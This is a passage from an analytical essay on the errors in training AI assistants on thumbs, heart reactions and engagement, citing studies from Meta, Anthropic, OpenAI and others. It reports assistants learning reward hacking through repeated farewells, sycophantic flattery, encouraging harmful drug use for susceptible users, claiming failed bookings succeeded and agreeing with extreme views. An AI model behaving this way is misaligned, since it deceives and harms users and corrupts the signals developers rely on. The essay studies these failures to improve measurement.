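The first bracket is specification error, because approving of a response on reading it is different from benefiting from it. The second is measurement error, because the tap differs from the approval it is meant to record. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that everyone reacts, so there is no nonresponse error.

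| | Plain answer | Warm answer | Warm minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits the user | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| User approves on reading | 60% | 66% | +6 points |
| User taps thumbs-up | 55% | 75% | +20 points |

The log overstates the case for the warm answer by 30 points, of which 16 are specification error and 14 are measurement error. A clearer button could remove at most the 14 points of measurement error. The warm answer would still be ahead by 6 points, so training would still favour it even though it helps fewer people.

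Relief and agreement usually cause specification error. Someone who reads that a mole is harmless may sincerely approve of the answer, whether or not it is true. Politeness causes measurement error, since the user taps a positive reaction without approving of the answer. So does a good mood at the end of a chat, if the user reacts to the last answer to show thanks for the whole conversation.

### Why Meta chose hearts

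Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and easy to read as positive or negative. They compared three reactions on a new user's first day with whether that user was still active in the second week, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts sent and how often the user generated images. Each figure below corresponds to a 10-percentage-point increase in a reaction's share.

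| Reaction on the first day | Odds of staying active |
|---|---|
| Heart | 8% higher |
| Thumbs-up | 5% higher |
| Thumbs-down | 7% lower |

These associations may not be causal, because people who enjoy chatting may both leave hearts and come back, whatever the assistant writes. The association is also weak for changes as small as those training produced. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate of 0.1%, and the most successful heart-trained version raised that rate by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a gain of that size would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

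A heart is clearly positive, but it doesn't show what the user liked. When the team read through answers with hearts, they found mostly encouraging replies, replies that ended a conversation on a good note, and factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. Only the hearts on factual answers have much to do with accuracy, and even those reflect what the user believed rather than whether the answer was correct.

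### What training on hearts changed

Meta also tested the three versions of its assistant offline. The table shows the offline results alongside the live results already described, and the column headings give the weight on the hearts reward.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in live use | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
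| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Length of answers | Baseline | +1% | −2% |

The helpfulness losses of 4% and 16% are hard to interpret as percentages, because the helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers and its scores have no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better sense of their size. An answer with the baseline's average score would beat one with the 0.1 version's average score 52% of the time, and one with the 0.3 version's average score 56% of the time, so the second loss is noticeable but not severe.

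The hearts model also penalised some appropriate refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. These low scores may be accurate if the target is the user's approval, but they are errors if it includes the user's safety or anyone else's. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but filtering made little difference, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward. That did not fully offset the bias. Both heart-trained versions had more safety violations than the baseline and refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

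The farewells are the most visible mistake but explain little of the gain in hearts. If the extra farewells in the 0.3 version earned hearts at twice the average rate, as farewells did in the training data, they would account for about 2 percentage points of the 28-point gain. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be part of what people want.

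The drop in follow-up questions was part of a wider tendency to close conversations. In one example, a farewell scored highly as a reply to a user's greeting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the 0.3 version replied to each message with a goodbye. Han and colleagues saw this repetition only in that version and count it as reward hacking, meaning that training raised the score without improving the answer. The milder version nearly tripled its use of "bye" but didn't repeat itself, so the change is harder to spot in any single conversation.

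### What a correlation of 0.95 establishes

Meta calculated the 0.95 correlation mentioned earlier by having its reward model score ten earlier versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then comparing the average scores with changes in the rate of heart reactions in live tests. Han and colleagues conclude that the score can help decide whether to release a new version, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

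Such a test can validate only the prediction of hearts. Suppose each of the ten versions had been warmer and less accurate than the one before, and users had given more hearts for the warmth. A reward model that detected warmth would have passed with the same correlation. If hearts were uncorrelated with benefit across the ten versions, a score with a 0.95 correlation with hearts could have a correlation of at most 0.31 with benefit, since √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31. To validate hearts as a signal of benefit, Meta would need to measure benefit separately for each version.

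The model's scores still predicted hearts even after the assistant had trained on them. The average score rose by 18% for the 0.1 version and 33% for the 0.3 version, and each figure falls within the 95% interval for that version's actual gain in hearts. This comparison alone would have given a team no reason to suspect a problem with farewells.

In a second test, the model scored a randomly chosen answer with a heart above a randomly chosen answer without one 85% of the time. But the two answers come from different conversations, so the model can do well by using differences between the conversations rather than between the answers. For example, if 60% of answers with hearts and 10% of other answers follow a message of thanks, a model that scored answers only on whether they followed thanks would reach 75%, counting ties as half. Han and colleagues found that their model was poor at telling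 factual answers from non-factual ones, and judged it useful mainly for tone and style.

They also checked whether a model can learn to compare answers from reactions to unrelated conversations. They took a public dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This suggests that losing the pairs does little harm. It is weaker evidence about heart reactions, because each label came from an annotator who had compared two answers to the same prompt, and was not affected by the goodbyes and good moods that influence reactions in a live chat.

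### Credit for the wrong answer

Meta's character team also trained models to predict reactions. Nie and colleagues describe four faults that made these models unsuitable as direct rewards, but do not report how common each fault is.

| Fault | What users do | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Ignore an early clarifying question, then react to the final answer | To prefer wordy answers to clarifying questions |
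| Ending bias | Give a thumbs-up as they leave, when thanks and good wishes are common | To prefer flattery |
| Different ratios by task | Leave a different mix of thumbs-up and thumbs-down for romantic role-play than for image generation | To detect the task instead of judging quality |
| Carry-over from earlier turns | React in a conversation that has already gone well or badly | To score the mood of earlier turns more than the last answer |

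Delayed feedback can make a useful question look like a failure. Suppose someone asks for a travel plan. If the assistant writes one immediately, the plan gets a thumbs-up 3% of the time. If the assistant first asks about the budget, the question gets a thumbs-up 0.1% of the time, but the better plan that follows gets one 5% of the time. A reward model that scores single answers rates the immediate plan above the question (3% against 0.1%). Crediting the final reaction to the whole conversation favours asking first (5% against 3%), but it also credits every other turn, whether or not it helped.

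Delayed feedback and ending bias affect answers to the same prompt differently, so they change what the assistant learns. Ratios that differ by task and an earlier turn that put the user in a good mood each add the same error to every answer to a prompt. These shared errors matter mainly when a developer selects the best conversations from a whole log. They also let a reward model predict held-out reactions well while learning little about the answers.

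Nie and colleagues found that the thumbs-up model's scores largely agreed with those of the reward model they had trained on annotators' preferences. The thumbs-up scores also generally rose from the seventh to the twelfth version of the character model, although engagement fell when the twelfth went live. The researchers now use the thumbs-up model as an additional score when choosing among candidate answers for training, and no longer consider it suitable for reinforcement learning. They compare the ending bias to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

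Some unwanted changes in style don't come from the reward. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversation history, because a language model tends to imitate the style of earlier turns. If an assistant becomes warmer after training on reactions, an auditor should therefore check whether the prompts contained warm answers before attributing the change to the thumbs.

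### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

The farewells wasted a few users' time. Anthropic has studied a more serious specification error, in which users approve of conversations that may leave them worse off. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples include Claude confirming a theory that others are persecuting the user, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing intimate messages for the user to send word for word.

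Anthropic found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The potential for distortion was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of chats that asked Claude for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships.

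To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers turned to a different dataset of 563,612 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion did better, as noted earlier, but ratings changed when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened:

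| What the potential distortion affected | Approval when there was potential | Approval when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above 79.8% | Above 79.8% |
| Value judgements | Above 79.8% | Substantially below 79.8% |
| Actions | Above 79.8% | Substantially below 79.8% |

Some people who had sent messages written by Claude returned to the conversation to say that they regretted it at once, or that the words weren't their own. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them and kept approving. Asking users to rate a conversation again later therefore corrects the first rating only if they have found out that something went wrong.

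Approval after actions is low partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. They could see only one conversation at a time, and the signs they looked for often included expressions of regret. Someone pleased with a message they sent had less reason to return and say so. The finding therefore shows that people who regret acting on an answer rate it badly, but not what share of those who act come to regret it.

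Timing may also explain the higher approval before any action. The share of positive ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while conversations with the potential for distortion became more common, especially after May 2025. If all of these conversations had taken place from June onwards, and users had rated them like any others from those months, about 83% of their ratings would have been positive, 3 points above the overall figure. *Who's in Charge?* found the same pattern in every subject area, so a change of topics is a less likely explanation. A comparison within each month would show whether timing explains the higher approval.

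A reward model need not inherit the preference for distorting answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best using an Anthropic preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of distorting ones. This suggests that careful training data can remove most of the preference seen in raw thumbs ratings, but not make the model score distorting answers lower than others. The model that graded the answers was noisy, which may have hidden a small effect in either direction.

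### When a few users reward harmful answers

Averages over all users can also hide what an assistant learns to do with a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users played by other language models. They repeated the cycle of conversation, feedback and training several times. Each of four scenarios gave the assistant an opportunity to win approval in a harmful way:

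| Scenario | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or talk the user out of the booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

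Most errors in thumbs and other reactions are specification errors. A traveller who wrongly believes that the flight is booked gives a sincere thumbs-up, and redesigning the button would not change that.

Williams and colleagues then set up the therapy scenario so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The trained assistant learned to recognise these users from details in their background and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the background did not describe the users as gullible.

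The training formula from earlier shows why the small size of the susceptible group offers little protection. Suppose the original model encourages harm in 1% of its answers, whoever is asking. Susceptible users give encouragement 1 point more than good advice, everyone else gives it 1 point less, and β is 0.1. If the assistant can tell the groups apart, encouragement rises to 99.6% of answers to susceptible users and falls almost to zero for the rest. Across all users, encouragement rises only from 1% to 2% of answers, so a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of finding no example.

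Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Adding safety examples to the training data also had little effect in the therapy scenario, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful-looking examples often helped, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch.

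The main limitation is that no real person gave any feedback. Williams and colleagues themselves call one scenario unrealistic because its users had a good experience whenever they chose the harmful option. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users give feedback this way.

Later studies have provided more realistic evidence for parts of the argument. Besides the test with real shoppers described earlier, Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate ratings raised simulated customers' satisfaction while the true value of their purchases fell below zero, so buying nothing would have been better on average. Meta's experiment showed that training on real reactions can teach an assistant a minor trick, and Anthropic's data showed that real users approved of potentially harmful conversations. None of these studies tested whether training on real reactions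 teaches an assistant to single out a susceptible minority.

### Measuring random mistakes

A simple way to estimate how often taps go wrong is to ask for the same judgement twice. If each tap has the same probability ε of misreporting the user's approval, and mistakes on the two occasions are independent, the share of users who give different answers is

d = 2ε(1 − ε), so ε = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

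If 18% of users change their answer when asked again, the error rate is 10%. This method misses mistakes that users make consistently. Someone who always gives a thumbs-up out of politeness will give the same answer both times.

Studies of regret also need this result as a baseline. Suppose 60% of users approve of an answer and 10% of taps are wrong. Of those who gave a thumbs-up, 15.5% would give a thumbs-down if asked again, without having changed their minds. A developer who re-contacted only the users who gave a thumbs-up a month later could easily mistake these reversals for disappointment. To avoid this, the developer should re-contact a random sample of everyone who was asked, and ask some of them again after an hour, before they have had time to act on the answer.

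Noise can also hide a reward model's progress. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies. On labels from one randomly chosen annotator, their trained models picked the preferred reply 59–60% of the time, about the same as an untrained model's 59%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%. A reward model tested on only one reaction per reply could likewise seem to have learned nothing. But pairs that everyone agrees on are probably easier than the rest, so a developer should report both figures.

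### Measuring differential mistakes

For some questions the developer knows the right answer, because the code passes its tests or the fact is in a reliable reference. The share of thumbs-up for correct and incorrect answers then shows how well reactions track accuracy. It helps to split the results by tone, as in this invented example:

| Share of reactions that are thumbs-up | Plain answers | Warm answers |
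|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 88% |
| Incorrect | 40% | 65% |

Warmth adds 8 points to correct answers and 25 to incorrect ones, so users are worse at noticing mistakes in warm answers. Differences in who asks and who reacts could produce the same table, so the developer needs to compare similar questions and users. The developer can use mistakes the assistant already makes instead of giving people wrong answers on purpose. The method does not work for questions without a reference answer, such as whether to leave a partner.

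Comparing matched answers isolates the effect of tone more directly. A writer or a language model produces a plain and a warm version of the same answer, and judges who don't know the purpose check that both contain the same information. Before involving users, the developer can score both versions with the reward model to see how strongly training would favour warmth. The same check works for an answer with and without a farewell.

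The developer can't tell from the scores whether warmth deserves any advantage it gets. To find out, the developer shows each user one of the two versions at random, asks a random subset whether the answer itself was good, and later asks the same people whether it helped. Taps and the responses to these two questions correspond to the rows of the first table. The gap between the versions was 20 points in taps and 6 in approval, so the difference of 14 points estimates the measurement error. The gap in the later judgement was −10, so the specification error is the difference between 6 and −10, or 16 points.

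Detecting the 6-point gap in approval with 80% probability takes about 1,000 replies per version, while 350 are enough for the later 10-point gap. If only some people reply, the developer also has to correct for differences between those who reply and those who don't.

### Choosing when to ask

How long to wait before asking users about an answer depends on the task. A day is enough to try a recipe or run a piece of code, but the result of a job application may take a month. By then more people will ignore the question, and those who reply may have forgotten the answer unless they can see it again.

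The browser extension built by Gebreegziabher and colleagues waits for a related event before asking for a second rating, instead of using a fixed delay. It covers nine subjects, such as travel and job applications, and also asks whether the conversation influenced the person's decision. The event only prompts the person to reflect and doesn't show that the conversation led to the outcome, since someone who asked about destinations and later received a booking confirmation might have booked the same trip anyway. In the trial, 71 of 182 conversations received a second rating, so a developer would need to ask about some of the remaining 61% in another way.

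Liang and colleagues explain that information about the outcome should help because someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can make that prediction too optimistic. It has no such influence over an outcome the person has seen. For the same reason, the information must come from somewhere other than the assistant. People who adopted false beliefs during conversations with Claude kept approving of them, and asking again a month later would probably have produced more approval. In such cases the developer needs an expert or a reliable record to supply the missing fact.

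Random timing also helps to separate users' opinion of an answer from their mood. A developer can choose a turn at random and ask about that answer, either immediately or at the end of the conversation. Suppose 35% of users call a clarifying question useful when asked immediately, and 75% do so after seeing the final answer. The increase could mean that they now understand why the question was needed, or that they are pleased with how the chat went. Good mood is the more likely explanation if approval of unrelated earlier answers also rises by 40 points, but if it rises by only 5, most of the increase is specific to the clarifying question.

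## Measurement error in engagement

Few users tap a heart or thumb, but nearly all of them produce engagement data, because each user either sends another message or stops, and either returns the next day or doesn't. The log records these actions fairly accurately but not the reasons for them, and users often send another message because an answer failed.

### One action, two reasons

| Measure | What the log records | A good reason | A bad reason |
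|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Another message within ten minutes | The answer prompted a new question | The answer was wrong, so the user asks again |
| Session length | Messages or minutes in one sitting | The user is working through a long task | The user can't get a usable answer, or finds it hard to stop |
| Return | Activity on a later day | The assistant was useful | The user relies on it for reassurance, or yesterday's fix broke |
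| Copying | A press of the copy button | The user puts the text to use | The user pastes it into another assistant to have it checked |

The ten-minute window comes from Nie and colleagues, who trained a model to predict whether users of Meta's characters would continue. They now use this model the same way as their thumbs-up model.

Some errors in these records are measurement errors in the strict sense. A user who cooks the recipe and returns an hour later to say thanks counts as having stopped. A session timer keeps running while a browser tab sits open, and a copy button misses screenshots. Better logging would fix many of these errors, but not the ambiguity in the last two columns of the table, which is a specification error.

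The amount users type is just as ambiguous. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) uses the total length of the user's replies as a reward, on the grounds that it is a proxy for engagement and that many providers charge by the amount of text. The assistant would get a higher reward from a user who has to explain a problem three times than from one who says "thanks". But in a mental-health chat, longer messages may show that someone is opening up.

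### When failure keeps people talking

Suppose answer A solves the problem for 80% of users and answer B for 50%. Suppose also that 20% of users whose problem is solved continue the conversation, compared with 70% of those whose problem isn't.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, and the user continues | 0.8 × 20% = 16% | 0.5 × 20% = 10% |
| Unsolved, and the user continues | 0.2 × 70% = 14% | 0.5 × 70% = 35% |
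| Continuations in the log | 30% | 45% |

A reward model fitted to this log scores B 0.65 higher than A. If the original model writes both kinds of answer equally often and β is 1, training on this reward raises B's share from 50% to 66%. Training on whether the problem was solved would instead lower it to 20%. The continuation rate rises from 37.5% to 40%, which looks like progress on a dashboard, but the share of problems solved falls from 65% to 60%.

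Nobody is missing from this log, so weighting for nonresponse can't help. The ranking is backwards because dissatisfied users continue the conversation more often than satisfied ones. In other uses, satisfied users may continue more often. For example, someone who enjoys the first chapter of a story may ask for a second. If 50% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied ones continue, the continuation rate is 46% for A and 40% for B, which is the right order.

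Even then, the assistant can change the continuation rates. If B ended every answer with an offer to do something more, and this added 10 percentage points to both of its rates, B would get 50% and move ahead of A without solving any more problems.

### The case for engagement

Engagement has advantages over reactions. It covers nearly all users and requires no effort from them. It is also hard for users to fake. A polite person can tap a heart for an answer they didn't like, but few would use an assistant for twenty minutes a day for a month out of politeness. Engagement also reflects what people choose when they have alternatives, so a developer who overrules those choices needs some reason to think their own judgment is better than the user's.

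Return rates can also reflect failures that don't show up in quick ratings, since a shopper who was misled about a product may not ask the same assistant next time.

In some products, people can benefit only if they come back. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) makes this argument for Ash, a mental-health assistant trained in the study using a prediction of whether each user will return. It cites an earlier finding that people who engaged more with Ash also improved more on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression. This is a good reason to care about return visits, though part of the association could arise because people who were already getting better were more likely to keep using Ash.

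MIT Media Lab, by contrast, reports that in its joint work with OpenAI on ChatGPT, extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes. It stresses that the correlations are not causal. People who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more. More use accompanies better outcomes in one product and worse outcomes in another, so a developer can't assume whether the correlation will be positive or negative. Neither correlation shows how outcomes would change if training increased use.

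### Wanting less than one takes

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue against the assumption of revealed preference, which is that people's choices show what they want. In their example, a party guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, reasoning that the guest obviously likes them, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. The platform in their model sells no advertising and aims only to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it judges their happiness by how much they consume.

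The model describes someone reading a stream of posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability q that the user still has something to gain from another. There is also a probability p that the last item was so tempting that the user takes the next one on impulse, without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If v is the average value of a worthwhile item and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, then on average

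session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun. Take v = 1.5 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Worthwhile for longer | 0.867 | 0 | 7.5 items | 3.75 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.714 | 7.5 items | 0 |

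Both changes lengthen the average session by half, but one makes the user better off and the other removes all the benefit of visiting. If p rises any further, a user who can foresee the overrun stops visiting, and engagement drops from 7.5 items to zero. A team that tracked only session length would see months of apparent improvement before suddenly losing the user.

How well this carries over to assistants is uncertain. A feed supplies the next item automatically, while a chatbot user has to write something and so has a moment to reconsider. That moment is shorter when the assistant ends with an offer, because the user only has to type "yes". Under the model's assumption that users know what an average visit is worth to them, return visits are a safer measure than session length, because people decide whether to visit before temptation starts. But someone whose assistant flatters or misinforms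 them may overestimate what they gain and deliberately come back.

The best field evidence for such a conflict comes from social media feeds. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted replies, retweets and other engagement, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

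Readers rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So engagement was a weak indicator of what people said they wanted on average, and was misleading for political tweets.

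When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but with the drawback that this was mainly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Applying the results to assistants requires even more caution, because Twitter's algorithm selected among tweets that other people had written, while an assistant writes the text itself. An assistant can therefore adapt to a user more closely than a feed can, but most requests it receives have nothing to do with politics.

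Some direct evidence on long chatbot sessions comes from an extreme group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chats of people whose conversations had spiralled into delusion, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The romantic messages may not have lengthened the conversations, since a person already absorbed in a chat is more likely both to stay and to become romantic. But a reward for session length would credit these messages even if they had not lengthened the conversation.

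### Engagement as the goal: Meta's characters

Most developers describe engagement as a by-product of usefulness, but Nie and colleagues state that increasing it was their goal for Meta's AI characters. They measured it in two ways. *Breadth* is the share of days in the test on which a user was active, averaged over all users. *Depth* is the total amount of activity, such as messages sent, averaged over users who were active during the test. For each new version, Meta randomly assigned users to the old or the new model, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared the two groups for seven days.

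| | Version 11 | Version 12 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in breadth (95% interval) | +4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | +0.05% (−0.4 to 0.5) | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) |
| Change in depth (95% interval) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| Reward model's win rate, user traffic | 66.5% | 70.7% | 68.1% |
| Reward model's win rate, internal traffic | 63.7% | 43.7% | 57.3% |

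The win rate is how often a reward model scored the new version's answer above the previous version's answer to the same prompt. Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on users' prompts, but its users talked less. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model overrated. Version 12's low win rate on prompts from internal testers was a warning sign of this overfitting.

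Nie and colleagues don't say which rewards version 12 was trained on, so its failure doesn't prove that optimising for engagement backfires. They describe the main reward in reinforcement learning as a preference model trained on paid annotators' rankings of which reply was more engaging. In some experiments they also used models of user behaviour, such as the one for continuing within ten minutes, as auxiliary rewards. They later give version 12's failure, along with the faults they found in the thumbs models, as a reason for keeping the behaviour models out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that behaviour may have played some part. The failure shows that a reward meant to represent engagement can fail to track it, but not whether that reward came from annotators or from logs.

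Meta's remedy was to keep win rates below 65%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit. The internal win rate fits the results better. Among the eight versions released after the public launch, the three with the lowest internal win rates (versions 8, 12 and 15, all between 43% and 51%) were also the three whose change in breadth was indistinguishable from zero. Eight versions are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that checking a reward on prompts from a different source works better than capping its score. A second reward model, which compared pairs of answers directly, also gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on users' prompts, so adding another model on the same traffic would have given no warning.

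Version 12 failed by Meta's own standard, and Meta could see this within a week. Versions 11 and 14 met that standard, but the tests did not measure whether the people who talked more were better off. A gain in breadth also does not show what kind of change produced it. Some of the changes that accompanied the growth were plainly good. Between versions 2 and 8, for example, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Others simply added something to do, such as generating images, which raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9.

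### Return visits and the April 2025 update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of GPT-4o shows what happens when a company uses return visits as a check on approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by April 2025, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure inside the company. Engineers had built many candidate updates and tested a handful on users. One, known as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

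The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway on a Friday and withdrew it by Sunday, after users complained loudly. Its staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. They did not identify return visits as the cause, but the test had included return visits and still missed the problem. Flattery can raise both approval and return visits, so agreement between the two measures is weak evidence that either is accurate.

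OpenAI had relied on user approval for some time. According to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, the company trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model so much that engineers kept using the signals, even though some staff warned that this could make it unsafe.

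OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, states that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked". OpenAI says it does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness. Its advertising principles, which Reece (2026) quoted in January, repeat that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Reece, a software developer, doubted that a company earning money from advertisements could easily avoid wanting to show more of them.

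These statements are compatible with pursuing another kind of engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target can shape an assistant even if no reward model includes it, because managers use it to decide which version to release.

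Training can also balance behavioural signals with measures of correctness. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the router, which chooses between a quick model and a slower reasoning model for each request, learns from when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. A switch to the slower model could mean that the first answer was poor or that the user is cautious by habit. Measuring correctness helps to distinguish these explanations, at least for questions with a checkable answer.

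Even users' own explanations do not always settle what their engagement means. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. Some were deeply attached to it, and one wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved. Their loyalty could be evidence of comfort that newer models did not provide, of dependence, or of both in the same person, and a log of daily visits would look the same in each case.

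### Finding out why people continue

The simplest remedy is to ask users in randomly chosen sessions, including those that ended after one answer, whether their problem was solved and whether they spent more time than they wanted. In the example of answers A and B, about 40 replies for each would usually be enough to detect the difference between 80% and 50% solved, if the people who reply resemble those who don't.

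Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. They also suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay. In the earlier table, users of the moreish content wanted 5 items and took 7.5, an overrun of 2.5 items. The overrun equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.714. Eliminating this regretted use would be a poor goal, because people who never visit have none. With an assistant, the analyst should also compare sessions on similar tasks, since a long session may be unsatisfying only because the problem was hard.

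The same survey lets the developer separate continuations after solved problems from those after unsolved ones. Once the developer knows that 20% of users continue after a solution and 70% after a failure, the continuation rate becomes informative:

share solved = (70% − continuation rate) / (70% − 20%)

A rate of 30% then implies that 80% of problems were solved, and a rate of 45% implies 50%. This makes a misleading signal useful and easy to collect, but only while the two rates stay the same for every kind of answer. If A began to end with an offer that added 10 points to both of its rates, its continuation rate would rise to 40% and the formula would estimate its success at 60% instead of 80%. The developer therefore has to repeat the survey for each new style. A language model could sort follow-up messages into repeated requests, corrections and new questions, which would reveal many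 failures without a survey, though it would miss users who gave up without replying.

Seven-day tests can't show whether people tire of an assistant or come to regret using it. For that, a developer can run a long holdout, in which a random group of users keeps the old version for several months. The comparison should include everyone originally assigned to each version. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 users, and these are the figures for the third month:

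| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 600 | 450 | −25% |
| Messages per active user | 20 | 26 | +30% |
| Messages in total | 12,000 | 11,700 | −2.5% |

A measure like Meta's depth would show a 30% improvement because it leaves out the people who left. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend watching the number of active users for this reason. A holdout still measures only engagement, so it should end with a survey of both groups, including those who left. Holdouts also don't suit every change, since a company shouldn't withhold a safety fix from thousands of people to run a comparison.

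Developers can also change how easy it is to continue. ChatGPT has shown reminders to take a break during long sessions since August 2025, and a company could show them to a random half of eligible users. Suppose 60% of long coding sessions and 60% of long companionship chats would continue for another ten minutes without a reminder, and that a reminder lowers this to 57% for coding and 35% for companionship. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the larger drop would be a sign of impulse, because a user who still wants to continue can dismiss the reminder. But a reminder may embarrass someone who was getting real comfort, so the developer should ask both groups the next day whether they were glad they stopped or carried on.

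A developer can also test this by removing closing offers from a random share of answers. If continuations fall from 45% to 35% while users report as many solved problems and are no less satisfied, the offers were raising engagement by ten percentage points with no apparent benefit to users. If the share of solved problems falls too, some of the offers were useful, and the developer can look for the tasks where they helped.

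## Measurement error in operational records

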